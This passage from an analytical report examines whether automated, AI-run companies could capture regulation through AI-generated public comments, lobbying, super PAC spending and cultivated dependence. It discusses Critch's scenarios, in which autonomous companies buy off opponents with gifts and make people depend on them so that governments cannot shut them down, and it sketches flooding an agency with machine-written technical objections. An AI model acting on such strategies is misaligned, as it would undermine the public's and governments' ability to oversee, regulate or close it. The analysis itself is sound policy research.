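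The district received more than 20,000 emails against the rules. Most items on its agenda get only a few comments, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. The emails came through CiviClick, a company in Washington that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". It was hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

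The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. It then voted seven to four to consider weaker options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*.

#### Were the emails fake?

Some of the emails seem to have been fake. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and got five replies. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Staff also found several emails that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

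Three out of five is a very weak basis for an estimate. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share of people who knew nothing about their emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They weren't a random sample, because 97 per cent of the people contacted didn't reply, and someone whose name had been misused may have been more likely to answer. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

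It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura and the *Los Angeles Times* that the company had not used AI tools in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI to personalise messages. He had earlier said that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts his denial. The district has not established that AI was involved, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The evidence therefore does not fully support the headline on the reprinted investigation.

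In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that spring. In the Bay Area, ten people whose names appeared on emails against air quality rules said they hadn't sent them. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, also sent through CiviClick, and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

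California changed its open-meeting and public-records laws to exclude AI systems from the definition of a "person". The bill took its last step on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Its sponsor wanted agencies to be able to ignore comments from AI. Two civil liberties groups objected that it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded. They have a point, since the emails in Southern California carried people's names. An agency that receives such an email first has to discover that the person named didn't send it, and the new definition doesn't help with that.

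#### Did the emails decide the vote?

People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink also claimed that they "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said so in a sponsored article promoting the campaign, and a consultant who wants more clients has a good reason to exaggerate.

The board also faced other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. The gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to write letters and testify. A federal prosecutor appointed by President Trump had warned he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and an appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's gas ban. About 250 people joined the meeting, in person or online. Speakers against the rules talked about "forced electrification"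 and gas bans, although the rules banned nothing, according to Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025).

Members who voted against the rules mentioned the cost to property owners and the strain on the electricity grid. Ten days after the meeting, *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (Orange County Board of Supervisors, 2025) credited the more than 250 people who "spoke out", a figure that matches the turnout at the meeting, not the number of emails.

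If two members had voted the other way, the rules would have passed. The 20,000 emails could have swayed two members, but the mayors or the threat of a lawsuit are equally plausible explanations. No member has said that the emails were the reason for their vote.

The case is still a better warning than the FCC's. The FCC's majority had made up its mind, and its members did not have to face voters. The air district's board includes local elected officials who may lose their seats if they misjudge public opinion, so angry emails matter more to them. The board was also used to receiving only a handful of comments and had no sense of what a normal campaign looked like. Automated companies using fake support to influence regulation would probably do better with boards like this one than with federal agencies. Local rules on land, water and electricity would matter a great deal to companies like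 those in Critch's story, which need factories and power.

### How many comments does AI write now?

Probably few in ordinary proceedings, and more where feelings run high. Nobody has counted them across the government.

The IRS is the clearest case of a federal agency receiving AI-written comments. In August 2023 it proposed a rule about reporting sales of digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and 44,821 comments appeared on the government's website. Some commenters told the agency they had used AI, and GAO confirmed this. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make it harder for officials to hear their own views. A rule on tax credits for clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments later that year, but in that case interest groups had simply given their members templates.

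IRS officials told GAO that AI made their work harder because it writes a different comment for each person, even when everyone is making the same point. The IRS has software that finds duplicates and near-duplicates but has used it on only about five proposed rules, and officials sometimes find it quicker to sort comments by hand. The agency has no way to identify AI-written comments. GAO recommended a policy for handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, disagreed, saying its existing guidelines reflected long experience with mass comments and were deliberately flexible. GAO pointed out that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments.

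The flood did not stop the cryptocurrency rule. Officials said the number of comments had not substantially changed their timetable for either rule, and they'd had enough staff at the time. The Treasury and the IRS issued the cryptocurrency rule in two parts, in July and December 2024. In 2025 Congress, which was free to reject the rule for any reason, cancelled the December part. This gave the rule's opponents what they had failed to get from the agency with tens of thousands of comments.

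The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* looked for AI-written comments in two more recent FCC proceedings, one on replacing old telephone networks and one on satellite licensing. The institute's staff ran all 144 comments through Pangram, which estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram classified 131 as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. (The institute had Claude write the post reporting these results.) In one of the mixed cases, a satellite company's filing, it appeared that a human wrote the pages on the company's own circumstances and AI wrote the more routine arguments.

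The sample is small and comes from a kind of proceeding unlikely to attract a flood of comments. Most comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, which write under their own names and gain nothing from sending a thousand copies. The institute acknowledges these limits and adds that detection programs make mistakes. Its result is still evidence against the idea that machine-written text had taken over every docket.

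Legal scholars were fairly calm about fake and machine-written comments before AI writing tools became common. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, concluded that such comments were not yet a crisis for regulators. A few weeks after ChatGPT's release, GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) thought the tool was unlikely to create new problems, given agencies' existing safeguards. That view was reasonable for federal agencies, and the IRS's experience mostly supports it, but it looks less safe for local boards. By June 2026, Bloomberg was reporting that energy projects and environmental rules often attracted large numbers of comments written with automation and AI (quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process*, 2026).

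### Which comments change rules?

In *Lost in the Flood?*, political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues compared proposed EPA rules with final ones to see whose requests the agency granted. They found it less responsive to mass comment campaigns than to detailed technical comments. Tran and colleagues relied on this finding to exclude mass campaigns from the data for their study of comments on AI policy, published in November 2026.

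In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on several dozen rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. The effect was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

The comments behind that last result came mostly from real organisations with something specific to say, so it is not good evidence that flooding works. An official learns more when ten manufacturers independently report that a deadline is impossible than when one does, but ten thousand emails from members of the public who appear to share one opinion add very little. The finding also can't fully separate influence from good timing, since businesses may comment most when they expect the agency to give way. The agency may also be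 correcting real mistakes that only the industry could have noticed.

Other research suggests that agencies often answer comments without acting on them. Tran and colleagues describe Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule did not change. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups in order to reject them, and Love argues that they did so to protect the rule in court.

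These studies probably understate the overall influence of business. An agency has usually worked on a proposal for months or years before publishing it, and companies may have talked to the agency throughout. Any changes they won during that time are already in the proposal, so comparing the proposed and final rules won't reveal them.

#### Charities that repeat their donors

Companies can make their views appear to have independent support without inventing commenters. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues examined US rulemaking records from 2003 to 2015 and grants from companies' foundations to non-profits. Shortly after receiving a grant, a non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor. Its comments were also more similar to the donor's than other non-profits' comments on the same rule were.

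When a company's recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comment. This could mean that the grantees' comments helped the company, since an official may take an argument more seriously after hearing it from both a company and a charity. But agencies also discuss arguments to reject them, as Love found, so similar wording doesn't prove that the company got its way. The grants may not have bought the comments either, since a company might give to charities that already agree with it, and the money might only enable them to comment.

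Grants to real organisations that comment on regulations should worry us more than fake emails. The grants are legal and hard to trace, and an agency that telephones the organisations will get an honest confirmation. Their comments can also raise substantive points that agencies have to answer. An automated company would need only money to do this. It would also need the organisations' support more than an ordinary company does, because it wouldn't have thousands of employees who might write to an agency to protect their jobs.

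Tran and colleagues' data on AI policy can be read as mildly reassuring, because businesses were no more likely than other commenters to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations, of every kind, accounted for 55 per cent of self-citations. But when businesses did cite themselves, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

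The study provides little evidence about floods of comments because it was designed to exclude them. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments. They removed 10,452 very short ones, mostly from individuals, as well as duplicates from mass campaigns. They also looked at who wrote each comment, not who funded the writer, so a charity that repeated its donor's views would have counted as civil society.

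### What it would take to exhaust an agency

Suppose an official needs three minutes to read and sort a comment. The IRS's 44,821 comments on cryptocurrency would take about 2,240 hours, a little more than one person's working year. That is a nuisance for a large agency, which is consistent with officials' claim that the rule wasn't delayed. The FCC's 22 million comments would keep more than 500 people busy for a year. But software could reduce 17 million of them to 20 templates, which an official could read in an hour.

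AI removes this shortcut if every comment is worded differently. Once the comments are grouped, the agency doesn't necessarily have more work, because 20,000 differently worded emails about the price of a furnace still make one point. Agencies could use AI to group comments by meaning instead of wording, and some have started. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments by category. This is legally risky because agencies must be able to explain their reasoning, and it is often impossible to say why an AI system put a comment in one group rather than another. IRS lawyers told GAO that they would have to check whether AI analysis met the law's requirements before relying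 on it.

A flood of different arguments would be much harder to handle. If a company's AI wrote 2,000 comments, each raising a separate technical objection with its own data, the agency would have to decide which were significant and answer those. At an average of four hours per objection, that would take 8,000 hours, almost four times the work of the IRS's entire cryptocurrency docket, which had more than 20 times as many comments. If the agency missed an objection that turned out to be significant, the company could use the omission in court. The company would be achieving what Wagner calls information capture, for much less money and without having to lie about who it was.

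There is no sign that anyone had done this by late 2026. Agencies could defend themselves to some extent by limiting the length of comments or responding briefly to weak objections, and judges might lose patience with a company that sent 2,000 of them. The objections would also have to be good enough to need an answer, which made them expensive when only human experts could write them. AI reduces this cost the most, so we can't infer much about how well agencies would cope from past comment floods, which were cheap to produce because the comments had little substance.

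Exhaustion mainly causes delay, so it mainly helps those who are happy with the current rules, such as an automated company facing its first serious regulation. But agencies generally have to take comments before they repeal a rule too, as the FCC did in 2017. Once strict rules on automated companies were in force, the companies' opponents could use the same method to slow any attempt to repeal those rules.

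## How much policy can campaign and lobbying money buy?

Political influence looks surprisingly cheap compared with what governments hand out. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1972, when US campaigns cost about $200 million and the government decisions at stake were worth hundreds of billions. He asked why companies spend so little if policy is so valuable and politicians sell it.

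A little money may be enough to buy policy, in which case automated companies with huge profits could buy almost any policy they wanted. But companies may spend little on campaigns and lobbying because money doesn't buy much, and then huge profits would help them less.

### Tullock's puzzle

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) compares political donations in the 2000 election with the government money at stake. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts. Crop producers and processors gave $3.3 million and received $22.1 billion in loans and price supports. An earlier researcher had estimated that $192,000 in sugar industry contributions in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, a return of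 about 26,000 to one.

If returns like that were common, companies would have kept adding money until the returns fell, but they didn't. Two fifths of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had no political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's managers can donate to candidates. A PAC could give a candidate up to $10,000 over two years, but the average corporate donation was about $1,400, so the legal limit rarely held companies back.

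Ansolabehere and colleagues then reviewed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC donations changed votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, the donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite effect to what donors wanted. They also ran their own test, using scores from 0 to 100 for how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's score by at most 2 points, while replacing the member with one from the other party changed the score by more than 30. When they compared each member's scores across years, which removes the influence of lasting beliefs, the effect of money disappeared.

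Their explanation is that most campaign money comes from people who aren't trying to buy policy. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in donations averaging about $115. They gave for much the same reasons people give to charity. A politician who can raise money from them doesn't need to do what any particular company wants.

This is good evidence that donations rarely change how members vote, but votes are the most public thing members do. A company might get more from a sentence added to a bill in committee, or from a bill that never reaches a vote. The data also predate the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, which let independent groups spend unlimited sums on elections.

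Donation records also miss threats that work before anyone spends anything. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, compare counting only the money spent to judging the role of guns in robbery only from cases where someone fires one.

Corporate PACs get nearly all their money from managers, so a company without human managers would have hardly anyone to ask. It would probably have to fund independent groups instead. An AI manager would also have little reason to give out of enthusiasm for a candidate, unless its training had produced that enthusiasm. It would give when it expected a return, and it might stop if the returns were as poor as Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest.

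### Does the richer side win?

Companies spend more on lobbying than on donations, and the largest study of lobbying also found that money mattered less than most people expect. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed a random sample of 98 issues on which groups were lobbying the federal government from 1999 to 2002. They added up each group's members, budget, staff, hired lobbyists and political spending, and recorded who got what they wanted, according to AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block Change*. Their 2009 book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, reports that 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure, so knowing which side was richer barely helped predict the winner.

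One of the 98 issues was a 3 per cent federal tax on telephone bills. Telecommunications companies and nearly 100 business and consumer groups wanted Congress to abolish it, and nobody organised against them. Congress still didn't abolish it during the study, partly because the economy weakened and members lost interest in tax cuts outside the president's plans.

The link between money and winning was weak mainly because rich groups were often on both sides. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain that each side usually included both rich and poor groups. If an oil company and an environmental charity oppose a bill that a carmaker and a trade union support, we can't predict much about who will win by adding up each side's money.

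Other readers find the study less reassuring. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that a 40 per cent success rate is excellent in a city where it is hard to get anything done. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that money doesn't bring victory but notes that it guarantees a place in the debate. The review adds that issues that matter to the poor are missing from Congress's agenda. The study could only compare groups that were already taking part. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that a small top tier of interest groups influences which policies pass, even though the total resources on each side cancel out.

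The weak link between money and success in 1999–2002 depended on rich groups opposing each other, so the finding would apply poorly to a bill that restricted automated companies in general. Those companies might disagree about tariffs or patents, but they would probably all oppose a law that made them hand decisions back to people. If they also held most of the country's wealth, few rich groups would be left to oppose them.

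### Meetings for donors

Donations do seem to help people get access to officials. In the summer of 2013, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. It called them "local campaign donors" in its requests to a randomly chosen third of the offices, and "local constituents" in otherwise identical requests to the rest.

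When an office thought it was dealing with ordinary constituents, the member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to attend a meeting 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for donors. With the next most senior staff included, the figures were 5.5 and 18.8 per cent. Donors were no more likely to get a meeting of any kind, but they met more senior people.

Random assignment rules out the usual objection that politicians and their donors simply agree with each other. But the 12.5 per cent represents only eight offices, and the 2.4 per cent only three. All the offices belonged to one party. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the meetings changed policy, since only nine members signed up to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups. The request didn't say that anyone had given money to that particular member, though, and a large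 donor whom the member knows personally would probably do better.

Donors may not get special treatment everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). The law requires officials to answer such requests, while members of Congress can choose whom to meet, so the two results are compatible.

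### Lower taxes

The clearest sign that lobbying pays comes from company taxes. *Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) studied all US firms with publicly available financial statements. Firms that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a lower effective tax rate (the share of profit that goes in tax) the next year. For the average firm that lobbied, spending 1 per cent more on lobbying was associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

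Suppose a firm makes $100 million in profit and spends $1 million on lobbying. By this estimate, another $10,000 of lobbying would save it at least $500,000 in tax. But the estimate can't hold for large increases. Even at the low end of the range, a firm that raised its lobbying by 70 per cent would have eliminated the 35 per cent federal tax rate of the time. Either the returns fall quickly as a firm spends more, or lobbying isn't the only cause of the lower taxes. A firm that expects a large tax break, for example, has more reason to lobby to protect it.

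Similarly, researchers at Arizona State University found that companies that both lobbied and gave money to members of the two tax-writing committees had lower and steadier tax rates in the long run, according to the public radio station KCUR (2014). The researchers concluded that companies benefit from continuing access and can't simply buy a tax break when they need one.

These results are more compatible with Baumgartner's than they look. As Olson would have expected, hardly anyone fights a tax break that goes to a single company, and *Lobbying and Taxes* describes the cost to the government as modest. Money probably buys small, unnoticed favours more reliably than it wins public fights. An automated company could collect many such favours, and AI would help it find them, but a law to close or break up automated companies would be fought over in public.

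### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to win such a fight in the November 2026 US midterm elections. They mostly used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot legally donate to candidates or coordinate with them.

Most of the money came from two rival networks (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its backers also wanted to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules, according to *What AI companies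 want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by late June, AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million on 35 elections and had achieved very little. Groups that favoured stronger safeguards had spent nearly $28 million of this, and their opponents had spent $22 million.

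More than half the total went to one contest, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while Public First and its allies spent $19 million supporting him.

Both networks were disappointed. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation. Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." The result doesn't prove that the $8 million worked, because observers had expected Lasher to win and he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Even if it did, Leading the Future only helped one supporter of regulation beat another.

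Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect trouble if they regulated AI without the industry, and Public First wanted them to expect help. A network can therefore benefit from a race even if its candidate loses, as long as politicians elsewhere notice. But the threat weakens when its targets keep winning, or when voters replace them with people who hold the same views.

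#### The results in November

The final results were no better for the industry. Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and that most Republicans backed by either network lost. In their biggest general election campaign, Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

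Public First's side did a little better in some races. Its network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, and he lost. But it also spent $960,000 to help a Republican win his primary in Alabama, and the Democrat kept the seat in November (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

The elections were a poor test of what money can do because Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Many of the industry's losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost with or without its help. A fairer test would compare them with Republicans in similar seats who received no AI money. If the supported candidates did two percentage points better, the money would have had an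 effect even though they lost.

### Crypto's winning record

The cryptocurrency industry had seemed to show how well this strategy could work. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed that 91 per cent of the candidates it backed won in 2024. When Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, lost his seat that year, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." In July 2025, with votes from both parties, Congress passed a law that the industry had wanted. The law covers stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar.

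Fairshake's win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the PAC mostly supported candidates who were going to win anyway. Stand With Crypto, an allied campaign group, endorsed 39 candidates in 2024, and forecasters had given 27 of them at least a 90 per cent chance. Molly White, a writer who tracks the industry's political spending, calls this a strategy of backing the winners. The strategy may still make sense for the donors, since it rewards friendly politicians and makes the PAC look powerful.

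In 2026, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported candidates who lost. Brown won a special election to return to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him, more than it had ever spent on a single race.

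Brown's two results could lead readers to give money too much credit or too little. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024, so any Democrat would have struggled there, and in 2026 Democrats did well almost everywhere. Fairshake may have shifted each result by a point or two. It took credit in 2024, when the national mood was on its side, and said much less about the result in 2026.

The crypto industry's super PACs did best in primaries. Of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million supported the winning side. Advertising might matter more in primaries because fewer people vote, and they can't choose by party when all the candidates belong to the same one, as they usually do. In a safe seat, the primary winner will almost certainly go to Congress, so a company could influence who holds the seat without having to sway a close race in November.

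Automated companies could probably use their money best here too. The large donors in 2026 were all people or companies run by people, and they disagreed about what the government should do, so spending by the two AI networks partly cancelled out. Automated companies might all spend on the same side if a law threatened all of them.

### If automated companies earned half the national income

Campaign spending in 2000 was about 0.04 per cent of national income. Suppose automated companies earned half the national income, and everyone else kept giving 0.04 per cent of theirs to campaigns. If the companies gave the same share, they would match everyone else's spending. If they gave 1 per cent, they would outspend everyone else by 25 to 1.

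How much that would buy depends on how quickly the returns fall. In a simple model that Tullock later proposed, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A side that spends as much as its opponents wins half the time. If it spends ten times as much, its chance rises to 91 per cent, and if it spends a hundred times as much, to 99 per cent. The returns flatten only when the side is already almost certain to win.

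In real elections, the effect of spending seems to level off much earlier. Most voters choose by party, and once they have seen an advertisement 20 times, they are unlikely to learn much from seeing it again. The $64 million spent in Ohio suggests that even a huge sum can't overcome a bad year and a well-known opponent. The access to Congress that money buys should level off too. Being a donor helps someone get a meeting partly because most people aren't donors. If every company that wanted a meeting had given money, a member of Congress would have to choose between them in some other way.

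The greater danger is that politicians would have no other source of money. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that companies have little leverage because individuals supply most campaign funds, and they found that how much individuals give depends mainly on their income. If people's share of national income fell, their share of campaign money would probably fall too, and politicians would depend more on the companies. Evidence from 2000 can't show how politicians would behave in that situation. Much would also depend on how much of the companies' income went to human shareholders, and on what those shareholders wanted.

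#### Would voters punish candidates for taking the money?

Some voters in 2026 seem to have done so. Andrews made Graham's support for data centres a central issue in her campaign, and voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October AI super PACs were changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

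The evidence that candidates lost their seats because of AI itself is weaker. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their AI policies and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". That means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people in the technology industry denied the results were a verdict on AI. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the national swing to the Democrats makes it hard to prove them wrong.

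Voters can punish a donor only if they know about it and care. The name of Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, doesn't reveal that AI investors fund it. In a survey that Rogelberg cites from the first half of 2026, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it was rising faster than any other. Data centres became a powerful issue later that year, partly because people saw them being built nearby and worried about their own bills. If automated companies made goods cheaper, as they do for years in Critch's story, voters would have less reason to object to their political spending.

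#### Is it cheaper to block a law than to pass one?

Blocking a bill in Congress is usually easier than passing one. A bill has to get through a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, and its opponents only need to stop it once. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance at each of these four stages, or about 41 per cent overall. Opponents can halve its overall chance by cutting its chance at one stage to 40 per cent. To double its overall chance, supporters would have to raise its chance at every stage to about 95 per cent. Baumgartner and his co-authors found the same bias towards the status quo, and lobbying against the Waxman-Markey climate bill had more effect per dollar than lobbying for it.

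Automated companies could lose most of the elections they spent money on and still keep enough allies on one committee to stop a bill there. This favours them for as long as existing law does not restrict them. An industry that needs only a few dependable allies can gain them by spending on races in safe seats, where Fairshake never lost in 2026.

But the advantage is smaller in a country with many legislatures. Leading the Future wants a national law that overrides state rules, so it needs Congress to pass one. Rogelberg notes that a slow Congress still suits the network, while a patchwork of state laws suits Anthropic and Public First. Without a national law, an automated company that wanted to avoid regulation would have to win in every large state. If it lost only in California, it would have to follow California's rules or give up the country's biggest state market.

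## Would the people who benefit from automated companies defend them?

An automated company would have hardly any employees to vote or protest on its behalf, but millions of people could still benefit from it as owners, customers, pensioners, landlords or recipients of public money. If a government tried to restrict the company, these people might object for their own reasons, and officials might find them harder to ignore than a lobbyist.

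### Gifts and dependence in Critch's story

In version 1d of the production web, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies are decentralised autonomous organisations, which are programs that make deals and hold money without managers. One of them gets rich on the stock market, buys control of large real estate firms and hires about 100,000 carpenters to build free solar-powered homes with the help of robots. More robots then replace the carpenters, who receive generous severance pay. Robotic farms offer free food to much of humanity. House prices fall, so many homeowners receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses "to deter them from regulatory opposition". Some religious leaders call it a miracle. A few officials worry, but governments move slowly because the companies seem to be doing good.

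The companies give these gifts to people with an obvious reason to complain, which is cheaper than pleasing everybody. But a gift gives its recipient little reason to defend the company afterwards. If the government closed the company, a homeowner who had been given a car would keep it, while a family that eats food from the company's farms would lose that food. Regular payments should therefore buy more loyalty than one-off gifts of the same value.

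In version 1c, people depend on the companies to survive. Some people ask governments to shut down the production web and return to an economy run by people. Governments realize this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so the companies stay open.

People would have a stronger reason to defend the companies if they depended on them to survive than if they only received gifts from them. Suppose someone cares only about staying alive and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the companies will eventually kill her. If closing them would only mean losing a car and some cheap furniture, she should want them closed. If it would also shut the farms that feed her, and give her a 30 per cent chance of starving to death, she should want them left open until she thinks they are more than 30 per cent likely to kill her. So the civil war in 1c could happen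 without anyone being grateful, greedy or deceived, as long as people had no other source of food.

Critch doesn't explain how people reach that point, but free or very cheap food could bring them there by putting ordinary farms out of business. His story also leaves out some slower options. A government could keep some farms and power stations under human control, or close the companies in stages. Either would make starvation less likely.

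### What each group would lose

Shareholders would notice a loss first, because share prices fall as soon as investors think a harmful law is likely. The AI industry has produced most of the US stock market's gains in recent years, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). About six in ten American adults own shares, directly or through a pension or fund, but the richest tenth of households own almost nine tenths of those shares by value. Most shareholders would therefore lose fairly little from a law that hurt AI companies.

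The people who benefit don't seem very protective of the AI industry so far. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Even if every opponent owned shares, they would make up only about 15 per cent of shareholders. But few people were probably thinking about their pensions when they answered, and a company could remind them.

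Shareholders can also leave more easily than anyone else, because an investor who fears a new law can sell their shares instead of writing to a politician.

Each customer would lose a little, so few would organise by themselves, as Olson's argument about small and scattered interests predicts. But an automated company would already have a way to contact all its customers, and it could organise them.

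Towns that host a company's buildings would lose jobs and taxes. Data centres are the nearest thing many towns have today to an automated plant. They create relatively few permanent jobs and often get generous tax breaks, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. The argument for one project was that it would bring more than 800 construction jobs, 100 well-paid permanent jobs and substantial property taxes, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* Most of those jobs would end when the building was finished.

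Even so, support for a single project can stop a law. In 2026 Maine's legislature voted to bar permits for data centres until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill because it didn't exempt one project with strong community support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). This is the clearest recent case of people who expected to benefit from the AI industry helping to block a restriction on it, and they had not yet received the benefits they were promised.

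A government that relies on a company's money can become one of its most committed defenders. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict about "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss a payment it owed the states under the 1998 tobacco settlement. Dozens of state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry only a few years earlier, then asked for a smaller bond because their states had come to rely on the settlement money, and the judge reduced it.

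Automated companies could create the same dependence on a larger scale, especially if they paid so much of a government's revenue that it needed little from its citizens. But their own lobbying for lower taxes might weaken that dependence, because a government that taxes a company lightly has less reason to keep it open. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat there in November, had called for an end to the exemption.

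### Companies that called on their supporters

Beneficiaries who dislike a rule may still do nothing about it. Several companies have tried to get them to act.

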